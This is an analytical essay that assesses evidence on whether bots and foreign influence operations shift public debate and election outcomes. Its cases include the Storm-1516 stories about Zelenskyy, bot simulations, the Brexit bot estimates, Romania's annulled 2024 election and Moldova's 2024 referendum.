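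The stories were unusually easy to track because they contained words that people hadn't previously used about Zelenskyy. Hardly anyone had mentioned him and Cartier together, for example, and the Cartier story is difficult to tell without naming the brand. The researchers counted the posts on X that contained his name and calculated the share that also contained the story's keyword. They mostly needed only these counts, which commercial monitoring tools can supply without the text of every post. They also read a large sample of full posts to check for anything unusual.

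| Average share of posts about Zelenskyy | Before the story | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing the story's keywords | Practically none | 7.5% | 1% |
| Linking him with corruption | 10% | About 17% | – |

A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changed at the same time. That is unlikely for the keywords, since no real event would have made people start discussing Zelenskyy and Cartier in the week the story appeared. It is a more serious worry for the second row, which uses a language model to interpret the posts, because real corruption news could have broken in some of those weeks.

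The second row is still informative because the shares for the keywords and for talk of corruption both rose by about seven percentage points, which suggests that the stories added to the accusations against Zelenskyy. If his critics had merely replaced one accusation with another, the keywords would have spread while talk of corruption stayed level.

The 7.5 per cent average is probably not typical of all the stories Storm-1516 invents, because the researchers chose well-documented ones, and a story that nobody repeats is less likely to be documented. The chosen stories may also have differed widely. If one had taken 40 per cent of the conversation, the other ten would have averaged only about 4 per cent. Most of the effect was gone by the second week.

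The researchers applied the same design to internet searches about Zelenskyy and his wife, and found that the stories had spread to Google. This is useful evidence because fake accounts on X don't produce Google searches, and search data also covers people who never post. But someone who searches for "Zelenskyy yacht" may believe the story or be looking for a fact-check.

### Influencers, bots and belief

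The Zelenskyy study is weak evidence about bots, because it measured the effect of a whole campaign in which influencers usually spread the stories. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), an earlier report on narrative laundering, distinguished this kind of campaign from the Internet Research Agency's, which invested heavily in fake personas. Unlike influencers, who already have an audience, the accounts in the Clemson network had hardly any real followers and might have posted the same stories without anyone repeating them.

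The study doesn't measure belief either. A post saying "Zelenskyy did not buy a yacht" counts towards the 7.5 per cent, as do jokes about the yacht and posts by the influencers. The figures are compatible with the null results on attitudes, since people can argue about a story for a week without changing their opinions.

Linvill thinks that changing what people discuss can be as powerful as changing what they believe, partly because policymakers may mistake one for the other. Members of Congress repeated the yacht story. Researchers could test whether this happens more generally by asking politicians to estimate their voters' opinions before and after such a story spreads, and comparing the estimates with polls.

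### How a false majority could silence people

Fake accounts could mislead ordinary users in a similar way. Renée DiResta, who formerly studied influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, argues in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* (Georgetown's McCourt School) that fake likes and shares make a position look more popular than it is.

In her theory of the spiral of silence, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation, so they speak less when those around them seem to disagree. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which discourages others who share their view. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues explain in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (2021) that the apparent consensus can be the view of a more vocal minority. They cite evidence that what people see online affects their estimate of public opinion,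 but only slightly.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process with and without bots. Each simulated person, or agent, follows simple rules:

1. It has one of two opinions, which it never changes. Each opinion is equally common.
2. It has a fixed tendency to censor itself, between 0 and 1, and a level of confidence that can change.
3. At each step it looks at the neighbours who are speaking. It subtracts the number who disagree from the number who agree and divides by the total. Silent neighbours don't count.
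4. It adds the result to a running score, which can't fall below zero, and converts the score to a confidence level between 0 and 1.
5. It speaks if its confidence is higher than its tendency to censor itself.

For example, suppose an agent has a self-censorship level of 0.3 and a running score of 0.5. Three of its speaking neighbours agree with it and two disagree, so it adds (3 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.2. The new score of 0.7 converts to a confidence of about 0.34, which is above 0.3, so the agent speaks. If two bots join the other side, it instead adds (3 − 4) ÷ 7, or about −0.14. Its confidence is then about 0.18, so it stays silent and no longer encourages anyone else.

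In these simulations one opinion came to dominate, and the most central agent held it 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of the network could tip the visible majority in two out of three cases, depending on their positions and how densely the network was connected.

Two out of three is a smaller effect than it sounds, because each side should win about half the time when opinion is evenly divided and there are no bots. If the two out of three are the runs that the bots' side won, the bots raised that side's chances from about 50 to 67 per cent. That would be a large effect for so few accounts, but it would have changed the winner in only about one run in six.

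The result also depends on how closely the simulated network resembles a real one. Wang (2014), in *Bringing Reference Groups Back*, simulated people who also paid attention to a reference group, such as friends or family. A spiral of silence was then no longer guaranteed, and it lasted only if the mass media were strong enough compared with those groups.

| Assumption | Why it matters | What would test it |
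|---|---|---|
| Opinion is evenly split | A small push can decide an even contest. In tests by Cabrera and colleagues, minorities below about 30 per cent fell almost silent without any bots | Polls from before the bots appeared |
| People see the bots and count them like anyone else | A bot followed only by other bots can't discourage a person | Platform records of who saw the posts, and surveys asking whether those people thought the accounts were real |
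| People judge opinion only from neighbours who speak | Friends, polls and news may matter more | Surveys asking people what others believe and how they know |
| The network has no separate communities | A minority can keep talking within its own group | Maps of who interacts with whom |
| The bots all support one side | Opposing bots may partly cancel out | A confirmed list of accounts and what they posted |

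The second assumption is the hardest to reconcile with the botnets found so far. A bot in the simulation is connected to other agents and influences them as much as a person would, but most known botnets have had trouble getting real people to notice them.

Researchers could test the theory by showing randomly chosen people the same discussion with or without added bot comments. They could then ask participants what share of the public they think holds each view, and whether they would post their own opinion under their own name. The theory predicts that people whose side looks unpopular will overestimate how many others disagree with them and become less willing to post, while their private opinions stay the same. Because voting is private, someone silenced by bots on X can still vote as they intended.

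### Bots and the ties between activists

Political bots might also affect participation by weakening relationships within a movement. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, looked for this effect in about 2.5 million tweets from 7 and 8 June 2020, at the height of the Black Lives Matter protests over the killing of George Floyd. They kept the 92,078 accounts at the core of the repost network and examined their reposts again in early September.

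They measured cohesion in two ways. The first was the share of pairs among a person's human contacts that were connected to each other. Five contacts form ten pairs, so three connected pairs would give a score of 0.3. The second was the density of human ties within small communities. On both measures, greater contact with bots in June went with a larger fall in cohesion, mainly among supporters of the movement.

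This finding depends heavily on how the researchers labelled the bots. They counted an account as a bot if Botometer scored it above 0.65 and at least one of their own trained models also classified it as one. By this rule, 55 per cent of the core accounts were bots and 30 per cent were human, with the rest uncertain. It is hard to believe that bots outnumbered people by almost two to one at the centre of such a large protest movement.

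Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds up to 0.75 and got similar results. But the share of bots was still at least 42 per cent, and a stricter threshold doesn't help if the program gives real people very high scores. Many of the "bots" could have been people who posted intensively about the protests. In that case, the study may have found that circles formed around a sudden event broke up more than established ones. The researchers controlled for people's ties in May, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

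The results for people not classed as supporters also fit the theory poorly. In a version of the analysis that allows for overlap between people's networks, more contact with bots went with looser ties among supporters (a coefficient of −0.065) and tighter ties among everyone else (+0.125). The study calls everyone else "detractors", but that group included neutral people and even mild supporters, because the dividing line was 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1.

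Li and colleagues write that bots may weaken activism by "dissolving the ties" that sustain it. Their data can't establish that the bots caused the change, or that anyone stopped protesting. A better test would compare similar groups of activists before and after a platform removed a confirmed botnet that had interacted with only some of them.

### Seeing bots among opponents

Fear of bots can damage a debate if people use it to dismiss real opponents. In a 2021 study, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge 24 Twitter profiles. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like than those they agreed with, whether or not the accounts were bots. The same year, Harry Yaojun Yan and colleagues reported an experiment with 656 people in which Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots, while Republicans were more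 likely to mistake conservative bots for people.

Both experiments asked people to judge profiles, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary arguments. Graphika's counts did not support the claim that the strikes on Yandex had silenced bots among political opponents, but the experiments help explain why that claim appealed to people.

X's August 2026 announcement about Chinese accounts had more evidence behind it, but commentators exaggerated it too. Only 200 of the roughly 200,000 accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy. X called the debate "legitimate" and did not claim that China had created the opposition to data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing.

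Some of the coverage was much less careful. Axios ran the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), though the article acknowledges that "organic opposition to data centers is very real". Berrien's *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy*, in the Daily Wire, emphasised the "staggering" 200,000 accounts and put the 200 at the centre of the operation.

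The announcement suited people who already doubted that the opposition was genuine. In June, Republicans in Congress had asked for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* describes a letter citing an energy-industry group's claim that environmental activists were creating "the false appearance of grassroots resistance".

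Polls and politicians' accounts suggest that the resistance was real. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, who had moved to restrict construction, told Fox News that he had listened to constituents and that China had nothing to do with it.

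Linvill searched an archive of posts from suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The Next Web reports that all 90 posts he found dated from January, before the first of the two surveys. Those posts therefore probably don't explain the rise in opposition, though he may not have found everything the 200 accounts wrote. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, so probably far more people read about the bots there than saw the bots' posts.

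### The case for exposing networks

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta warns against using foreign involvement to dismiss genuine opposition, as some on the left did with "Russian bots" after 2016. But she thinks X was right to act. She argues that even failed operations are worth disrupting, because fake accounts that stay online can build credibility.

Publishing the findings can also help other companies, governments and the public recognise similar attempts, as OpenAI intends with its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). For example, Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that illustrations in X's samples had already appeared in OpenAI's report. Kedian (2026) argues in *The Insiders Know How Covert Foreign Malign Influence Works. You Should Too* that teaching Americans how these campaigns work is part of defending the country.

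The companies that publish such findings may have reasons to emphasise them. Woolley told The Next Web that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building the centres. DiResta also has an interest, because she has worked for years on the kind of independent analysis she recommends, but her proposal would let others check the companies' claims.

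She gives an example from October 2022, when Twitter shared data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. Outside researchers found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84 per cent, had received no likes. Readers could therefore learn that the networks existed and that most of their posts had drawn little response.

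## Judging whether a result would have been different

If an operation changed some people's votes, whether it also changed the result depends on the margin, how many voters saw the posts and how much the posts moved them on average. The margin is public, and even rough guesses at the other two numbers can be enough to rule out a claim that the operation changed the result.

### The calculation

Take a referendum with 10 million votes that Yes wins by 51 per cent to 49. The margin is 2 points, or 200,000 votes. Because each switch counts twice, the bots would have had to move a net total of just over 100,000 people from No to Yes. In general:

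net share of exposed voters who must switch = margin in votes ÷ (2 × voters exposed)

If the posts reached 500,000 voters, 20 per cent of them must have switched to Yes for the posts to have decided the result. The survey of American Twitter users in 2016 is consistent with an effect of at most about one percentage point for the Internet Research Agency. An effect of that size would have switched 5,000 of these voters, and without them Yes would still have won by 190,000 votes instead of 200,000.

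An operation that worked entirely through turnout would have had to affect more than 200,000 people, or 40 per cent of those exposed, because each person affected changes the margin by only one vote. That may still be easier than persuading people to switch sides, because getting a supporter to vote doesn't require changing their mind.

In an election decided by districts, far fewer votes may need to change to reverse the result. Suppose the same 10 million people elect a parliament from 100 districts of 100,000 voters each. One party wins 51 seats to 49, and two of its seats have margins of 1,000 votes. If 501 of its voters in each of those two districts had switched to the other party, the other party would have won 51 to 49.

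| How the operation works | People it must affect | As a share of the voters exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching votes in one national count | Just over 100,000 | 20% of 500,000 |
| Changing turnout in one national count | Just over 200,000 | 40% of 500,000 |
| Switching votes in the two closest districts, with its audience spread evenly over the country | 1,002 | 10% of the 10,000 exposed there |
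| Switching votes in the two closest districts, after reaching everyone in them | 1,002 | 0.5% of 200,000 |

In the last row, a one-point effect is about twice what the operator needs. But the operator would have to know in advance which two districts would be closest, and then find the people who vote there. The parties will usually be campaigning hardest in those districts.

### The best-known estimate

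The most widely quoted estimate of how many votes bots moved comes from a 2018 working paper by the economists Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera. They calculated that bots could account for 1.76 percentage points of the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum and 3.23 points of the vote in the 2016 US election. The published version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (2021), revised these figures to 1.12 and 3.62. Its US figure is a gain for Clinton, though people often repeat the earlier 3.23 points as a gain for Trump.

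They got from tweets to votes in five steps:

1. They collected tweets and kept those whose keywords supported one side, about 2.7 million on Brexit and 7.2 million on the US election.
2. They looked for suspicious days on which an account tweeted unusually often, posted at least five times between midnight and 6 a.m., or repeated the same text three times. An account with suspicious activity on more than half its days counted as a bot, and there was an extra rule for busy new accounts.
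3. They estimated how many tweets by people followed each bot tweet, using ten-minute intervals. A tweet from a Leave bot went with about two more tweets from Leave supporters, mostly within a few hours.
4. They calculated what people would have tweeted without the bots. On the day before the referendum, 62.76 per cent of people's tweets supported Leave, compared with an estimated 60.69 per cent if there had been no bots.
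5. They compared regions of the UK and found that each extra point in Leave's share of tweets went with 0.54 points more in its share of the vote. Multiplying 0.54 by the difference of 2.07 gives 1.12.

Even if every step of the calculation is right, the bots did not decide the referendum. Leave won 51.9 per cent of the vote, and subtracting 1.12 percentage points leaves 50.8 per cent. Subtracting the working paper's 1.76 points still leaves slightly more than half. Gorodnichenko and colleagues nevertheless write that the difference could have been large enough to influence the outcome.

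In the calculation for the 2016 American election, tweets supporting Clinton surged just before the vote. Trump had 48.09 per cent of the tweets written by people and would have had an estimated 54.13 per cent without the bots. Taken literally, this means he would have won more votes without them.

The last step, from tweets to votes, is the weakest. Regions with many Leave supporters produce more Leave tweets and more Leave votes, but that doesn't mean the extra tweets cause the extra votes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues themselves call the relationship "not causal".

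The British estimate is also very imprecise, because it comes from only 12 regions. The paper's chart gives a slope of 0.51 (the calculation uses 0.54) with a standard error of 0.50. The 95 per cent interval for the bots' effect would then run from a loss of about 1.3 points for Leave to a gain of about 3.4, before allowing for errors in the earlier steps.

The third step assumes that people can react to bots within ten minutes but that bots don't react to people. If both groups suddenly tweet more, the rise in people's tweets is attributed to the bots. The assumption is doubtful here because the most active Leave account was a bot that reposted other users' tweets. Some evidence supports it, though. When England and Wales played in football's European Championship on 11 June 2016, people's tweets about Brexit fell sharply and the bots' hardly changed. Allowing for the number of news stories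 also made little difference to the results, but a count of stories from six British outlets could easily miss whatever set off a particular burst of tweets.

The bot labels have the usual problems of activity rules. Gorodnichenko and colleagues report that their labels matched Botometer's for 90 per cent of accounts, but they classed only 0.24 per cent of accounts as bots, so calling every account human would have matched Botometer about as often. Better evidence for the labels is that half of the accounts they classed as bots had later been closed or removed, compared with about a fifth of those they classed as human.

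Sorting tweets by keyword can also put them on the wrong side. One example bot in the paper's appendix mostly reposted Leave material, but it wrote sarcastically that Belgium was "loving being part of the eu" during a protest and added the Remain campaign's hashtag. About 10 per cent of active people in the Brexit data were found to have switched sides at some point after reposting a bot, but some of them may have been mocking the other side. The researchers also don't say how many people switched after reposting a person.

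### How the voting system changes the sum

Givi and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare how well different electoral systems withstand an attempt to shift opinion. Each simulated voter has a natural opinion, which it would hold in isolation, and interacts only with voters whose natural opinions are close enough to its own. Its final opinion is halfway between its natural opinion and the average opinion of those voters.

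Suppose 0 means complete support for party A and 1 complete support for party B. A voter with a natural opinion of 0.48, whose contacts average 0.44, ends up at 0.46 and votes for A. If the contacts' opinions don't change, an operator must push the voter's natural opinion above 0.56 to win that vote for B. In the model, voters who talk to many others were therefore harder to manipulate. Polarised electorates were easier to manipulate because their few undecided voters have few contacts.

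The operator in the model shifts one voter after another until the runner-up wins, starting with the least committed voters in the closest districts. The researchers ran this on 1,500 invented countries with two parties and measured the share of voters that the operator had to shift:

| System | How each state fills its seats | How often it was the hardest to overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | In proportion to the votes | About 65% |
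| Winner takes all | All to the leading party | About 25% |
| Single representative | One seat, to the leading party | Less than 10% |

Under proportional representation, each seat takes fewer votes to win, but the operator has to win more seats. With six parties, proportional representation was again most often the hardest system to overturn. A proportional system with ranked choices was the hardest second most often, but it was also the easiest about 30 per cent of the time.

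Part of the gap may come from the set-up, because the single-representative countries had only 16 to 20 seats each, while the others could have up to 300. However, a version based on the US House of Representatives supported the ranking, and the model's predictions of which House seats change hands had a correlation of 0.65 with what happened between 2012 and 2020.

The study assumes that propaganda shifts opinions, so it is not evidence that bots can do this. It also assumes that the operator knows the voters almost perfectly. Its ranking helps show which countries are more vulnerable to a given shift, but it doesn't cover two-round elections, such as the one Romania annulled in 2024.

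### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single figures in most polls, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9 per cent. He had promoted himself heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor, qualified for the runoff against him by finishing 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

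The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president, Klaus Iohannis, declassified documents from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The domestic intelligence service reported that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in support of Georgescu in the two weeks before the vote. The service said 797 of them had been created in 2016 and had done very little until 11 November. It also reported that one TikTok user had given $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

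Other influencers had accepted money to describe the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and comments under their videos pointed viewers to Georgescu. The documents compared the methods to Russian operations in other countries but contained very little evidence that outsiders could check.

On 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. The judges held that Georgescu's campaign had gained an unfair advantage by using digital technology in ways that were hidden from voters and broke electoral law. They also found that his declaration of zero spending was inconsistent with the scale of the campaign.

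The Romanian judges' findings were about whether the contest was fair. They annulled the vote without estimating how many people the campaign had won over, just as a sports tribunal can disqualify a runner for doping without working out how many seconds the drug saved. The standard set out by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, is also much lower than proof that the result changed. The commission said in January 2025 that courts should cancel elections only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities may have influenced the outcome, and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

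The published vote totals show how large the effect would have needed to be. Georgescu would have missed the runoff if about 351,000 of his 2.1 million voters had stayed at home, or if about 233,000 had switched to Lasconi and Ciolacu in almost equal numbers. Given how fast he rose, his campaign as a whole may well have won that many votes. But it included his own videos, paid influencers and genuine enthusiasts as well as fake accounts, and nobody has separated their effects.

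In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party denied intending to help Georgescu. TikTok said it had removed more than 27,000 accounts connected with a seller of fake engagement that had promoted Georgescu and a far-right party. In March 2025 prosecutors detained Bogdan Peșchir, the businessman they believed was behind the large gifts on TikTok, and accused him of corrupting voters.

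That September, Romania's prosecutor general blamed Russia for a broad campaign of online manipulation. He also charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which mainly concerned events after the annulment. Russia and Romanian funders could both have promoted Georgescu without working together.

The European Commission opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act on 17 December 2024. It concerns whether the company properly managed the risks to elections from its recommendation system, including coordinated or automated manipulation, and from paid political content. A platform can breach the Act even if no vote changes, so a ruling against TikTok would not show whether any votes changed in Romania.

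The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won the first round with 41 per cent, more than the two men's combined 37 per cent in November. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, then won the runoff by 53.6 per cent to 46.4. Simion's first-round vote is good evidence that many Romanians really wanted a nationalist candidate. It is weaker evidence of what voters wanted in 2024, because anger at the annulment may have won him support.

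### Moldova's tiny margin

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to write the aim of joining the European Union into their constitution. Yes won by 50.35 per cent to 49.65, a margin of 10,564 votes out of almost 1.5 million. If 5,283 Yes voters had voted No instead, the proposal would have failed.

Fake accounts were active during the campaign, and Facebook's owner, Meta, removed a network aimed at Russian-speaking Moldovans nine days before the vote. But Moldovan police described a much more direct attempt to change the result. They said a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 people in September and October to influence how they voted. Shor denied wrongdoing.

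Those recipients outnumbered the 5,283 decisive voters by about 25 to one. If a tenth of them switched from Yes to No for the money, Yes would have won by about 36,600 votes without the payments. How many switched is unknown, because ballots are secret. Some recipients would have voted No anyway, and some may have taken the money and voted Yes.

Showing that bots made the vote so close would require separating their effect from that of the payments. One way would be to compare places where Shor's network had recruited heavily with similar places where it hadn't, since social media posts would have reached both. If the No vote was unexpectedly high only where the network had recruited heavily, the payments would be the more likely explanation.

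A margin this small makes it easier for a small operation to change the result, but dozens of other things could also have been decisive. Most people who voted inside Moldova chose No, and votes from Moldovans abroad gave Yes its majority. Opponents complained that the government had opened only two polling stations in Russia, where many Moldovans live.

### Are referendums more exposed than elections?

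Opinions are probably easier to move in a referendum than in an election, because voters can't rely as much on party loyalty when the question is new or divides the parties. The result may also be harder to reverse, which gives a foreign government more reason to intervene. But how far these arguments apply depends on the subject. Many British people, for example, had held firm views on Europe for decades before the 2016 referendum.

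A national referendum is often harder to swing than an election because the votes are counted as a single total, with no decisive districts to target. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so reversing the Brexit result would have required about 635,000 people to switch, or 1.9 per cent of those who voted. In the 2016 US election, Trump owed his victory to about 78,000 votes in three states, so about 39,000 switches there, or 0.03 per cent of American voters, would have been enough. A referendum loses this protection when the national vote is as close as Moldova's.

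### What the assessments of 2024 and 2026 examined

US intelligence agencies finished a classified assessment of the 2024 presidential election in 2025. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said the assessment found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered. It did find influence campaigns by Russia, China and Iran, the most significant of which was Russia's, in support of Trump.

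This does not rule out that the campaigns changed votes. American officials generally use "interference" for attacks on the voting process, such as tampering with the count, and "influence" for attempts to sway voters. Their public report on 2016 explicitly left open whether Russia had affected the outcome. Intelligence agencies are well placed to find out what a foreign government ordered, but they would need voter surveys to measure the effect on voters.

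Before the midterms of November 2026, officials told Congress that AI tools had allowed a wider range of groups to run influence campaigns, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Matishak reports that the officials planned two more classified reports before the vote but no further public warnings. In 2024 the agencies sometimes issued public statements more than once a week. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) also describes weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. The lack of official warnings in October 2026 is therefore poor evidence that there was little foreign influence activity.

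Outsiders relied on what companies and monitoring groups chose to publish. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, used their threat reports to get a glimpse of how foreign governments were changing their tactics, not of how voters responded.

Assessments after the vote found little sign that AI ads or foreign meddling had swayed it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) quotes experts who thought the real harm might lie in deeper divisions and lost trust. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) also concludes that voters were not swayed, but it covers the campaigns' own advertisements rather than bots.

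Open Measures, a company that monitors social media, writes in *After the Vote* that none of the lawsuits, criminal charges and other actions by federal officials it lists appeared to have much impact on the results. That finding does not cover bots. On social media, Open Measures found thousands of accounts spreading rumours of fraud on election day, but the rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

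James Talarico won his Senate race in Texas, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. A Storm-1516 video that falsely accused him had an effect beyond social media. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. The operation did not defeat him, but it could still have reduced his vote.

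Comparing his result with the polls wouldn't reveal a small loss. Democrats across the country did better than the polls predicted, and a polling error of a few points would hide an effect of half a point. A study like the one of Twitter users in 2016 would be a better test, but researchers would need to have surveyed the same voters before the video appeared.
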